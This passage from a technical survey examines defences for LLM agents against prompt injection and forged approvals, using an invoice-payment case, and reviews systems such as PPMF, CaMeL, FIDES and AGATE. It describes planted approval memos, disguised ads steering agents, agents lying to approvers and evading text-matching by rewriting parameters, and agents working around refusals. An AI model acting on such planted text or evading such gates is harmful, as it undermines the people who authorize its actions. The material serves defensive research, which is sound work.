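Xu and colleagues label individual claims. In their example, a web page recommends a workflow for setting up monitors, and the model that writes the agent's notes records it as the user's own. The later agent then has an apparent reason to run the workflow, although the user never chose it.

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) stores each note with a record of its source, trust level, transformations, risk labels and whether it derives from outside material. The platform fills in the fields that carry authority. An attacker may control the outside material and imitate a user's confirmation in it, but cannot edit those fields or the rules that use them.

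Let q be a claim in a note m that matters to an action, such as who should receive a payment. Let o stand for any source that supports q. Then

auth(q, m) ≤ the lowest auth(o) among the sources o that support q

Only a recorded event, such as a user confirming the same kind of action on the same target, can raise the level of authority (auth).

Under Biba's rule, the assistant's note on invoice 4471 had a single label, level 1. With separate claims, the labels are

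auth(payee) = label(contract) = 2

auth(approval) = label(memo) = 1

The payment software can still use the payee from the contract, but the memo's claim about approval is too weak to authorize anything. If the controller's decision later arrives through her own system, the payment can go ahead even though the memo is still in the note. This is the best reply to the objection that low labels will spread until they block everything.

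PPMF requires more authority for riskier actions. Outside material is enough to justify a search, for example, but opening a saved workflow requires support from the user's history. Sending an email, deleting a file, making a payment or changing a password requires a recorded confirmation from the user.

Ordinary code finds the notes behind an action by following recorded identifiers or matching exact values such as account numbers. If several notes match, the code applies the lowest label among them. If the match is unclear, it considers every retrieved note. This prevents a confirmed note about something else from being used to authorize the payment.

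Xu and colleagues tested PPMF on notes written by several models. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many confirmed legitimate actions went through. Its results for the first two tests use notes by Qwen2.5-14B, and its results for the web tests use notes by Mistral-7B. In the web tests, an attack counted as successful only if it changed something on a local server, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

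| Test | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with PPMF | Confirmed actions completed with PPMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed cases | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 12 of 12 |
| AgentDojo tasks | 47 of 96 | 0 of 96 | 24 of 24 |
| Web tasks | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 |

A gate without reliable records also stopped these attacks, but in the constructed and web tests it blocked every confirmed action too, because without those records it could not distinguish confirmed actions from attacks.

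Notes can misstate where material came from even when few attacks succeed. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes for the AgentDojo tasks, only 8% of attacks succeeded without a defence, but 99% of the notes for the attack cases presented outside material as something like the user's history or an established workflow. Such a note could do harm later, in a task where the agent is more likely to act on it.

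Xu and colleagues also tested the system with damaged records. When they removed the source information from 20% of the records, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of risky actions as harmless, about 11% did. Since false information let attacks through in these tests and missing information did not, the company should restrict who can write the records even more carefully than it guards against gaps in them.

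The experiments did not include the official versions of CaMeL, Progent or FIDES. PPMF also has only one level for a user's confirmation. The clerk's confirmation would not be enough for invoice 4471, so the company would need to add a level reserved for the controller's decision.

### How much useful work low labels still block

Separate claims reduce the spread of low labels, but sometimes an agent has a good reason to act on untrusted information. For example, a new supplier's account number may first appear in an ordinary email. Both designs therefore need a way to raise a label. When Louck removed that option from TMA-NM, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

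With the option on, TMA-NM asks the user to confirm a value from an untrusted item if it finds only one trusted source for that value. Requiring more sources makes a mistaken payment less likely but leads to more requests for confirmation. Louck has not measured how often two independent sources are available in ordinary work.

Xu and colleagues ran 250 cases to test whether PPMF interfered with normal use. It asked for confirmation only in the 50 cases designed to need it. But they did not study people who receive such requests for months, and someone who has confirmed hundreds of harmless actions may confirm a harmful one without reading it.

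Separate labels also require knowing which source supports each claim. If code confirms that the account number in the payment matches the one in the contract, the number can reasonably carry the contract's label. But the model also read the memo, and the memo may still be why it chose that number.

Louck suggests a stronger form of tracking, in which each value carries a token of its authority from one step to the next, as in CaMeL and FIDES. This would help with disguised values, but it would not by itself stop the memo from influencing a choice between two trusted values. If the contract lists an old account and a new one, both numbers have the contract's label, and the memo could still lead the model to choose the wrong account. To prevent that, the company would need a rule in ordinary code that determines which account applies.

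## Where should the decision be made, if not in the model?

A rule about which account to pay or who must approve a large payment binds the assistant only if a program other than the model applies it. Usually, the model proposes an action, a policy written as ordinary code decides whether to allow it, and the tool enforces the decision before anything takes effect. The documents can still affect what the model proposes.

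### Invoice 4471 at the gate

Suppose that the assistant has read the folder, believes the memo, and generates this call:

```python
pay(invoice="4471", payee="supplier account", amount=8400)
```

So far, this is only a request. The payment tool passes it to the gate, which looks up everything else it needs. The table lists every input the policy reads.

| Input | Where the gate gets it | Entry for invoice 4471 |
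|---|---|---|
| Requested payment | The call | $8,400 to the supplier |
| Person making the request | The login service | The clerk |
| Approval threshold | The company's policy settings | $5,000 |
| Supplier's account | The supplier register | Matches the call |
| Amount owed | The accounts system | $8,400 |
| Earlier payments | The payment ledger | None |
| Controller's decision | A system that only she can write to | None |

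The policy allows the payment only if all of these conditions hold:

- the clerk may request payments;
- the account matches the register;
- the amount matches what the company owes;
- nobody has already paid the invoice;
- the amount is at most $5,000, or the controller has approved this payment.

Invoice 4471 meets the first four conditions and fails the last, so the gate refuses the payment. The sentence "Finance has approved payment of invoice 4471" is not one of the gate's inputs. The model made the request because of it, but more memos would not change the result. If the model added "approved=true" to its call, the gate would ignore it. If the controller later approved the payment in her own system, the same request would succeed.

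The arrangement also depends on where the company keeps its bank credentials. A refusal is final if the payment tool holds them and never acts without the gate's permission, but if the assistant can contact the bank directly, it can bypass the gate.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a similar separation for agents that manage cloud computers. The agent submits a proposal, and software turns it into a structured record of the change, the current state of the system, the relevant policies, the risk and the most that anyone may permit. Several independent evaluators judge the same record. If they approve it, the software issues a temporary credential limited to that action. For example, before an agent can shut down a server, the record must show the server's traffic, owner and dependencies. The agent's statement that the server "appears unused" would not be enough.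 The design assumes that attackers have not compromised this software and that agents cannot bypass it.

### The amount has to come from a document

The controller can record her approval directly, but the amount owed comes from the supplier's invoice. A policy that rejected every fact from a document would block every payment. The checks the gate needs depend on how it uses the amount.

The gate should apply the $5,000 threshold to the amount in the payment call, because that is the sum that will leave the account. It doesn't need the invoice for this. Suppose someone alters the invoice to say $4,900. If the gate checked the invoice while the tool paid the amount in the call, a payment of $8,400 could go through without approval. When the gate and the tool both use the amount in the call, the altered invoice can lead to an unapproved payment of at most $4,900.

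Someone could still split a large payment into several small ones, so the company also needs a limit on the total. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can limit both the amount of each request and the cumulative amount. If the software cannot determine a request's amount, the request does not qualify for a permission with such a limit.

Checking that the company owes the money is harder. A genuine invoice shows only that the supplier asked for $8,400. The gate must compare it with other records, such as a purchase order with the agreed price and a delivery record from the warehouse. Accountants call this a three-way match. If the company ordered 12 machines at $700 each and the warehouse received all 12, the company owes 12 × $700 = $8,400. If only 10 arrived, it owes $7,000, and the gate should stop the payment.

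This check is only as reliable as the method used to read the figures. Code can read the total from an electronic invoice with a fixed format, but a scanned page may need a language model, which could misread the number or follow instructions planted on the page. Comparing the result with the purchase order would catch many such errors, unless the same model also supplied the purchase order's figures. If the delivery record is missing, the payment should go to a person for review.

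### CaMeL fixes the plan before anyone reads the documents

The payment gate acts only after the folder has influenced everything the assistant did. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that restricts that influence from the start.

It builds on a design with two language models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, sees the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The other, the reader, sees the documents but has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the reader finds an email address and software stores it as a variable. The planner can then tell the email tool to use that variable without seeing the address.

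This design stops a document from adding steps to the plan, but the document can still corrupt a value the plan uses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind team with finding this flaw in his design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the reader to return a different address, and the planner will send the document there.

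CaMeL therefore tracks the values as well:

1. The planner turns the user's request, and nothing else, into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the reader whenever a step needs information from a document. The program specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from others keeps a record of theirs.
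4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

For example, the policy may let the assistant write to an address that came from an email only if the user already trusts it. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user.

A plan for invoice 4471 might read the amount from the invoice, look up the supplier's account and request the payment. The memo would have no effect on this plan because no step reads it. But a planner that had been told about the approval rule could also write this:

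```python
approved = ask_reader(folder, "Has finance approved invoice 4471?")
if approved:
    pay(payee, amount)
```

The reader finds the memo and answers yes, so the program reaches the payment with its plan unchanged. Unless the payment policy requires the controller's own decision, the memo again substitutes for that decision.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. Separating the two models fixes which steps are possible and in what order, but it does not guarantee that the values used to choose between those steps are true. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a plan has to allow for many situations the planner cannot see. These agents' plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated tasks.

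On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could make it follow a branch that the planner had written for real cookie notices, which led to an attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on data because a click on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to assess. The invoice company can close this gap with the check on the controller's decision, because a payment does have a fixed meaning.

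### FIDES hides what the planner does not need

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which chooses one action at a time, so it can base each choice on the results of earlier ones. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.

As under Biba's low-water mark, a single untrusted email would lower the label of every later choice the planner made. FIDES therefore stores the untrusted parts of a tool's output as variables and shows the planner only their names, while trusted parts, such as a system-generated date, remain visible. Before a tool runs, code replaces the names with the stored values and checks all the labels. Under the strictest policy, a call to tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ may go ahead only if

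label(f) ⊔ label(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ) = trusted

Here label(f) shows whether untrusted material could have influenced the choice of tool. ⊔ combines labels, and the result is "untrusted" if any of them is. A company can relax the rule for particular tools. For a tool that sends messages, it might require a trusted recipient but allow the text to quote an untrusted web page.

Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can ask a separate model without tools and accept only a yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let such an answer influence a consequential action, because it carries only one bit of information and is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

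This is reasonable for a calendar entry. But "Has finance approved invoice 4471?" also has a one-bit answer, and a "yes" could release $8,400. Restricting the answer limits how many different things an attacker can make the agent do, but the attacker may need only one.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without a policy and 21 on FIDES with its policy switched off, but none on either agent when policies were enforced. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded three successes against FIDES with its policy on, but the researchers judged that these were not real injections. The table shows the downsides of the protection when there were no attacks.

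| Tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the work the policy had blocked, except in travel, where the policy allowed most tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

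Some failures were intentional. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, but after reading the file it could no longer schedule a transaction. An assistant that pays invoices does very similar work, so the company can't expect a better model to recover all the lost usefulness there.

### What newer systems gain and lose

Since 2025, researchers have mostly tried to keep the protection while letting the system complete more of its tasks. They tested different models in different settings, so their figures can't be used to rank the approaches.

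*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its new system, also called SecureClaw, with CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers ran the test themselves, using their own adaptation of CaMeL's code, which may account for part of the gap.

In *SPA* (2026), the agent writes its plan first. In the most useful configuration, only four attacks succeeded, all of them in banking. Adding checks on labels stopped those four, so none of the 949 attacks succeeded, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. About half of the runs with these checks ended in a refusal, typically because the plan passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted data.

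*APPA* (2026) instead uses the policy to help an agent recover after a refusal. When attacked, APPA completed 69.2 to 76.7% of tasks without the attack succeeding, compared with 35.8 to 45.0% for one version of FIDES. The comparison covers only the configurations tested, and someone could write a better policy for FIDES.

Another approach is to remove labels that have spread too far. *Sightline* (November 2026) estimates which inputs an output depends on and keeps only their labels. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. A FIDES-like policy still blocked all 34 attack calls. But enforcement now relies on an estimate, and an attacker could try to make that estimate fail.

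*Environment Steering* (2026) reports that controls on data flow raised task completion on AgentDojo by an average of 12.7% and cut attack success by 23.7%. In AgentDyn, another benchmark in the paper, the attacker's text is in the same document as the facts the agent needs. The system had no trusted source to use instead, so it relied on rules about the content, which reduced successful attacks by an average of 40.9%. These rules can stop suspicious text, but a plausible false amount in an invoice would be hard to catch with them.

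A low attack rate doesn't show which part of a system kept it low. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes two kinds of defence that can both reach an attack rate of zero. One enforces a rule outside the model, while the other uses a stronger prompt and so depends on the model's behaviour, which may change on another benchmark. In the paper's full AgentDojo test, the attack rate was 4.3% without a defence, 1.9% with the stronger prompt and 0.5% with enforcement outside the model. A filter that removed tools reduced the rate to 0.0%, but the agent then completed only 25.0% of its tasks.

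### Who speaks, who authorizes and who acts

Researchers can measure what a gate contributes by counting the actions a model requests separately from those that take effect. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems in which several agents pass messages before one uses a tool. In its main example, an agent receives a claim that someone has approved a $100 expense, but the official record contradicts it.

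They describe such a system with three structures:

- The communication structure shows which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorization structure lists the groups of signers who can approve each action.
- The execution structure shows who can request the action and whether the tool checks for approval first.

An agent that forwards the claim about the expense only needs a place in the communication structure, which doesn't give it the right to sign the approval or access to the payment tool.

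When an agent requests a protected action x, it submits a proof π, which here means a set of signed statements. The tool accepts the proof only if the signatures concern this action, are recent enough and include a qualified group:

there is a group Q in 𝒬ₓ with Q ⊆ S(π)

𝒬ₓ is the set of groups that may approve x, and S(π) is the set of people or services whose signatures the tool has authenticated. Two signatures from the same signer count as one.

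The authority cut is the size of the smallest qualified group:

κ(x) = min |Q| over all Q in 𝒬ₓ

The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. If one signer is enough to produce a valid proof, the cut is 1. If any two of three signers are enough, the cut is 2.

The result assumes that the other signers are honest and that nobody can forge or share credentials. Wu and colleagues' three approvers would nominally have a cut of 2, but an attacker would need to compromise only the recovery system they share.

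#### Requests and completed actions

The clearest result comes from 48 tasks that sometimes included invalid proofs. Each of four models received 240 cases with a false claim and an invalid proof.

| Model | Requested the protected action | Action took effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

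The zeros follow from the design, because the tool rejects every invalid proof and the models had no other way to act. A check in the tool therefore does not depend on the model being cautious. The models' requests still matter, because if that check were faulty, Nemotron and Llama would have taken the action in more than half of these cases.

The gate refused 257 requests. After each refusal, the researchers gave the model the official record and let it choose again. It always chose a safe next step, such as seeking confirmation. A refusal therefore does not have to end the task if the system can also supply the correct information.

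#### Mixed effects of information about the source

Zhu and colleagues also varied what a message said about its source. No tool carried out the models' choices in this experiment, so the table shows only how often each model chose the protected action when the claim was false.

| Information in the message | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Wording that claimed authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
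| A verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Outdated or out-of-scope source information | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Irrelevant metadata | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

A verified identity made Nemotron stop acting whether claims were true or false, so Nemotron had not become better at spotting false ones. The identity may not have caused this, because irrelevant metadata also changed Nemotron's choices a great deal.

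In an earlier experiment, messages combined a verified identity with delegated authority. When the claim was false, these messages led Claude to choose the protected action 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 33.3 to 37.5 points more often. The increases were similar for both models when the claim was true.

The route a message took had little effect if its final wording stayed the same, and none of 27 comparisons met the study's standard for a large effect. When agents could rewrite messages, the results varied by model. In one setting, changing the route reduced wrongful actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and increased them by 6.7 points for Llama. Because both the route and the wording changed, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

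#### A valid proof of a false claim

In a last experiment, no false claim led to an action when an attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut. Once the number reached the cut, every false claim with a valid proof passed the gate. With a cut of 1, a single compromised signer was enough. The gate had worked correctly, because the required person had signed, but it could not independently check whether the claim was true.

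Only Llama took part in the full version of this experiment, partly because the researchers excluded models that did not show the required behaviour in a pilot. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how models behave, but the conclusion about the gate follows from the gate's rules.

Requiring more signers can also make a system less useful. In another experiment with a two-of-three rule, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. All the tasks in the study were artificial, so the percentages do not indicate how often such failures occur in real companies.

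### Checking both the permission and the data

An agent can have permission to use a tool and still send the wrong information through it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" from a file into a public internet address record. The "deployment check" is really a server password, and anyone who controls the address can now read it. The agent was allowed to read the file and update the record, but not to publish the password.

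AGATE therefore checks who authorized an action and where its data came from. As proof of authorization, it accepts only the operator's settings and approval events from the software that runs the agent. To trace data, it fingerprints short stretches of text that the agent has read and looks for those fingerprints in outgoing requests. It refuses any request that would send protected text somewhere the policy does not allow, even if the agent has permission to use the tool.

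In one test, a file in the agent's memory contained a false claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. When the operator had not listed any tools as permitted, AGATE blocked the refund for lack of authorization. When the operator had permitted the refund tool in general, the request passed that check, and only the check on data could stop it. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it listed the payment tool as "allowed" and relied on the prompt to enforce the approval rule.

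Text matching has two weaknesses, and both appeared in the tests. In one scenario, a forged note claimed that the user had given standing permission to delete emails. AGATE refused one request because its data matched a registered source. The agent then rewrote the parameters, which removed the matching text, and a later call that was still harmful reached a simulated tool for permanent deletion.

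AGATE also made the opposite error in ordinary work. It refused at least one request in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Of the eight refusals, five involved legitimate reuse of text, two came from mistaken matches between file names, and one correctly applied the policy. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. An invoice assistant would often have legitimate requests refused, because it has to copy account numbers and amounts from one place to another.

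It is also unclear how much each check contributes. The researchers did not compare the checks separately on the same platform, and on one platform AGATE could record suspicious requests but not stop them.

### What no gate can settle

A gate enforces its policy, including any mistakes in it. If someone mistakenly sets the approval threshold at $50,000, the payment for invoice 4471 will pass without the controller's approval. Other mistakes may be less obvious. AGATE's rule for recipients accepts a request if one of the recipients matches a permission, so a message to several people could include someone nobody had authorized. CaMeL's developers, quoted by Willison, acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies, which takes skill as well as time.

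False records can also satisfy a correct policy. If the supplier persuades a warehouse worker to record machines that never arrived, the invoice, purchase order and delivery record will all agree. Requiring additional independent records makes such fraud harder, but the gate can only compare the data that people and other systems have entered.

Other routes may bypass the gate. AGATE holds changes to protected memory files for review if the agent uses the normal writing tools, but a shell command could make the same changes unnoticed. The controller's password in the invoice folder would also give the agent a way around the gate. Before relying on a gate, the company needs a complete list of such routes, like the one Wu and colleagues draw up.

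An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's replies to its user as harmless in their policy, though they note that an email could instruct the model to produce an empty summary. The invoice assistant could likewise tell the clerk that finance has approved the payment and that the payment system has a fault. If the clerk has access to the bank and pays by hand, the gate never receives a request. The company can reduce this risk by showing the clerk the decision directly from the controller's system, next to whatever the assistant has written.

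## What can confer authority, if a document's say-so cannot?

The gate does not pay invoice 4471 until it finds the controller's decision in her own system. That record has to state exactly what she approved, because her decision confers authority over nothing else. If the system stored only the word "approved", the gate could not match her decision to a particular payment, and her approval of one invoice might release the money for another.

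### An approval for invoice 4471

Suppose that the controller approves the payment on Tuesday morning, and her system stores this record:

```
Approval:     318
Approved by:  finance controller, from her own login
Action:       bank payment
Invoice:      4471, with the hash of the version she saw
Payee:        supplier's account ending 2207
Amount:       $8,400
Policy:       payment rules, version 7
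Valid until:  Friday, 17:00
Uses:         1
```

Each line prevents a different mistake. Without the payee, for example, the money could go to another account, and without the last line, the company could pay the supplier twice. The table shows how later events affect the approval.

| Later event | Does approval 318 still permit the payment? |
|---|---|
| The controller withdraws it on Wednesday | No |
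| The supplier moves to a new bank account | No, because she approved a payment to the old one |
| The supplier sends a corrected invoice for $8,900 | No, because both the amount and the hash differ |
| The company starts to require two approvals above $8,000 | No, because she approved under version 7 of the rules |
| Friday evening arrives | No |
| The payment goes through | No, the approval is used up |
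| Someone edits or deletes the memo | Yes |
| The supplier changes its phone number | Yes, because the payment doesn't depend on it |

Banks in Europe already tie approval of a remote payment to its details. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes European rules under which the authentication code for a remote payment is valid for only one amount and one payee. The payer must see both, and changing either cancels the code.

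The memo would not be an approval even if someone copied all nine lines into it, because the permission comes from the controller's entry in her own system.

### Approvals that did not match what happened

Products in everyday use have failed to keep actions within what was approved. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories about the AI agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors had already fixed all the flaws.

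In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. Cursor, for example, asked users to approve a command without showing them all of its arguments, the details that determine what a command does. OpenClaw could run a command approved for one machine on another. When a user chose "Allow Always" for one exact command, OpenClaw also allowed the same program to run with different arguments.

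In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it. For instance, if a user approved running a script and someone then rewrote it, OpenClaw would still accept the approval. In another case, an operator tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting in a queue, and the action still went ahead.

Checking for changes since the approval would have caught only these five. Catching the other 12 would have required comparing the approval with the action itself. The advisories don't show how common such flaws are, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw and all 17 cover only problems that somebody found and reported.

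Kodathala and colleagues found the same weakness in software that developers use to build agents. They could test eight approval mechanisms to see whether an approval was tied to a particular action. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. LangGraph and Agno, for example, pause for approval and then carry out the action using whatever details are in storage when they resume. Anyone who can alter the stored details can therefore change a payment after a person has approved it.

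### Checking at the moment of payment

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check the approval at the last point where the system can still stop the action. For invoice 4471, the payment software would require all of the following:

- the controller's approval is still in force;
- the facts it depends on, such as the payment rules, are unchanged;
- any earlier steps it requires, such as the delivery check, are complete;
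- the requested payment is exactly the one she approved;
- nobody has cancelled the task.

A single approval has to meet every condition. Suppose that the supplier moves to a new account. A deputy controller issues approval 319 for a payment to that account and then withdraws it. A careless program might ask whether any approval is in force and find 318, then ask whether any approval names the current account and find 319. It would then pay the new account, although no approval in force permits that payment. If C is the set of approvals on offer, the correct rule is

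∃J ∈ C such that, for every condition k, J meets k

The careless program uses a weaker rule:

for every condition k, ∃J ∈ C such that J meets k

Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases, but it is easy to make when different systems store different parts of an approval.

The check and the payment must also form one indivisible step. Otherwise the controller could withdraw her approval just after the check, and the money would still leave. A database that holds both approvals and payments can run the check and the payment as one step. If they are in separate systems, the approval system can instead issue a reservation, a permit for this exact payment that works once and soon expires.

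A reservation can remain valid after approval is withdrawn. If it is valid for a time τ and each system's clock is within ε of the correct time, a payment can occur up to τ + 2ε after the approval system issued the reservation. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. Shorter reservations reduce this risk, but more of them expire before use. In a test with 16 simultaneous requests for unrelated records, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300.

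#### What agents do when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions that allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions for it still held. After the agent started, the software withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how many runs completed the task without authority.

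| Model | No signal of the change | A notice of the change | A tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some requests. Three models obeyed the rule almost perfectly when someone told them about the change, but only GPT-5.6 Sol routinely used the status tool. The agent could not have avoided many of the failures in the first column, because none of its tools could show that the approval was gone. Even a perfectly obedient model would need a check in the service that carries out the action.

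With that check in place, no unauthorized action took effect, which follows from the design because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. But refusals did not always end the work. In a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet were not told that they had lost permission to publish to the live system. In 11 of 12 runs, after being refused, they published to a test system, for which they had separate permission. Without the check, they published to the live system all 12 times.

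An agent can also invalidate its own approval by acting on it. In one test, all five models submitted two changes to a record together, both approved for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, made the second change anyway.

A strict check can refuse too much. When an approval covered an entire record, changes to a field the agent had never read caused three or four needless refusals per model. Approval 318 therefore names the supplier's bank account rather than the supplier's entire record.

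### Showing the approver what will happen

Even the most precise record is of little use if the controller saw something else when she clicked "approve". If the assistant writes the description on her screen, it could describe a payment of $840 to a familiar supplier while requesting $8,400 for a stranger. She would then have approved a different payment from the one requested.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that generates the description from the request itself. It converts the tool call into a fixed format and displays every recipient, amount and other detail on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. If the user approves, the phone signs a code computed from the call, and the gateway carries out the call it has stored, so the agent cannot substitute a different one.

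In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent blind-copies an attacker. The agent's description leaves out the extra recipient, but the gateway's card lists both addresses in its title. The researchers showed each version to 15 language models acting as approvers, a role some agent products already give to models instead of people. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

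Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw only the description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test emails, which contained placeholder text such as "<report placeholder>" that the models reasonably thought the user did not want to send. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

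The researchers also simulated approvers in AgentDojo tasks where the agent lied about its request. One approver compared the displayed action with the user's task. It let through 54% of attacks when the agent wrote the description and 3% when the gateway did. Another approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The card made no difference to this approver until the researchers removed the explanation, which reduced successful attacks to 5%. The language models were not misled in this way, but none of these results show how people would behave.

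### People who approve without reading

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

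Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
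| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen stated, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Extra information seems to account for most of the improvement. The benefit of organizing that information is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study was small, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. People may also do worse at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer and nobody has asked them to look for any.

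Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. That screen also relies on software to work out the consequence. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so some would never have appeared on a reviewer's screen.

Many people stop reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative; it might, for example, show the command to run a script but not what the script would do.

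A long record of approvals is weak evidence that a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners may keep approving out of fatigue or pressure to deliver. However, users who turn on automatic approval may still be supervising the agent. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

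If the controller approves invoice 4471 without reading the request, she has still approved it, and the gate will release the money. The company can make this less likely by asking her less often, which the $5,000 threshold already does. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became less careful with each request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The exact figures depend on their assumptions about fatigue. In the last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer required approval.

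Limiting requests also protects against an agent that keeps asking until somebody gives in. Kodathala and colleagues could test for such a limit in seven mechanisms. None had one, and in five a single step by the model could create 20 requests. Their own gateway had limits, but simulated approvers still gave in 45 to 60% of the time.

### Documents that do carry authority

People rely on documents for permission all the time. A bank pays out on a cheque, and a builder follows the plans. AI systems use similar documents, and a rule that no document may ever direct an agent would make many of them useless. In each of the following cases, someone with authority gave the document its force, and that person's act also limits that force.

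#### "Do what this email asks"

Suppose a supplier emails to request a delivery date and a copy of the purchase order, and the clerk tells the assistant to do what the email asks. The clerk's instruction permits the assistant to send both. It applies only to that email and cannot authorize anything beyond the clerk's own authority. If the supplier also demands $8,400 in the email, the assistant still needs the controller's approval to pay.

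It is harder to say which requests the clerk meant to allow. AuthGraph, a system by Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, tries to determine this from the user's words alone:

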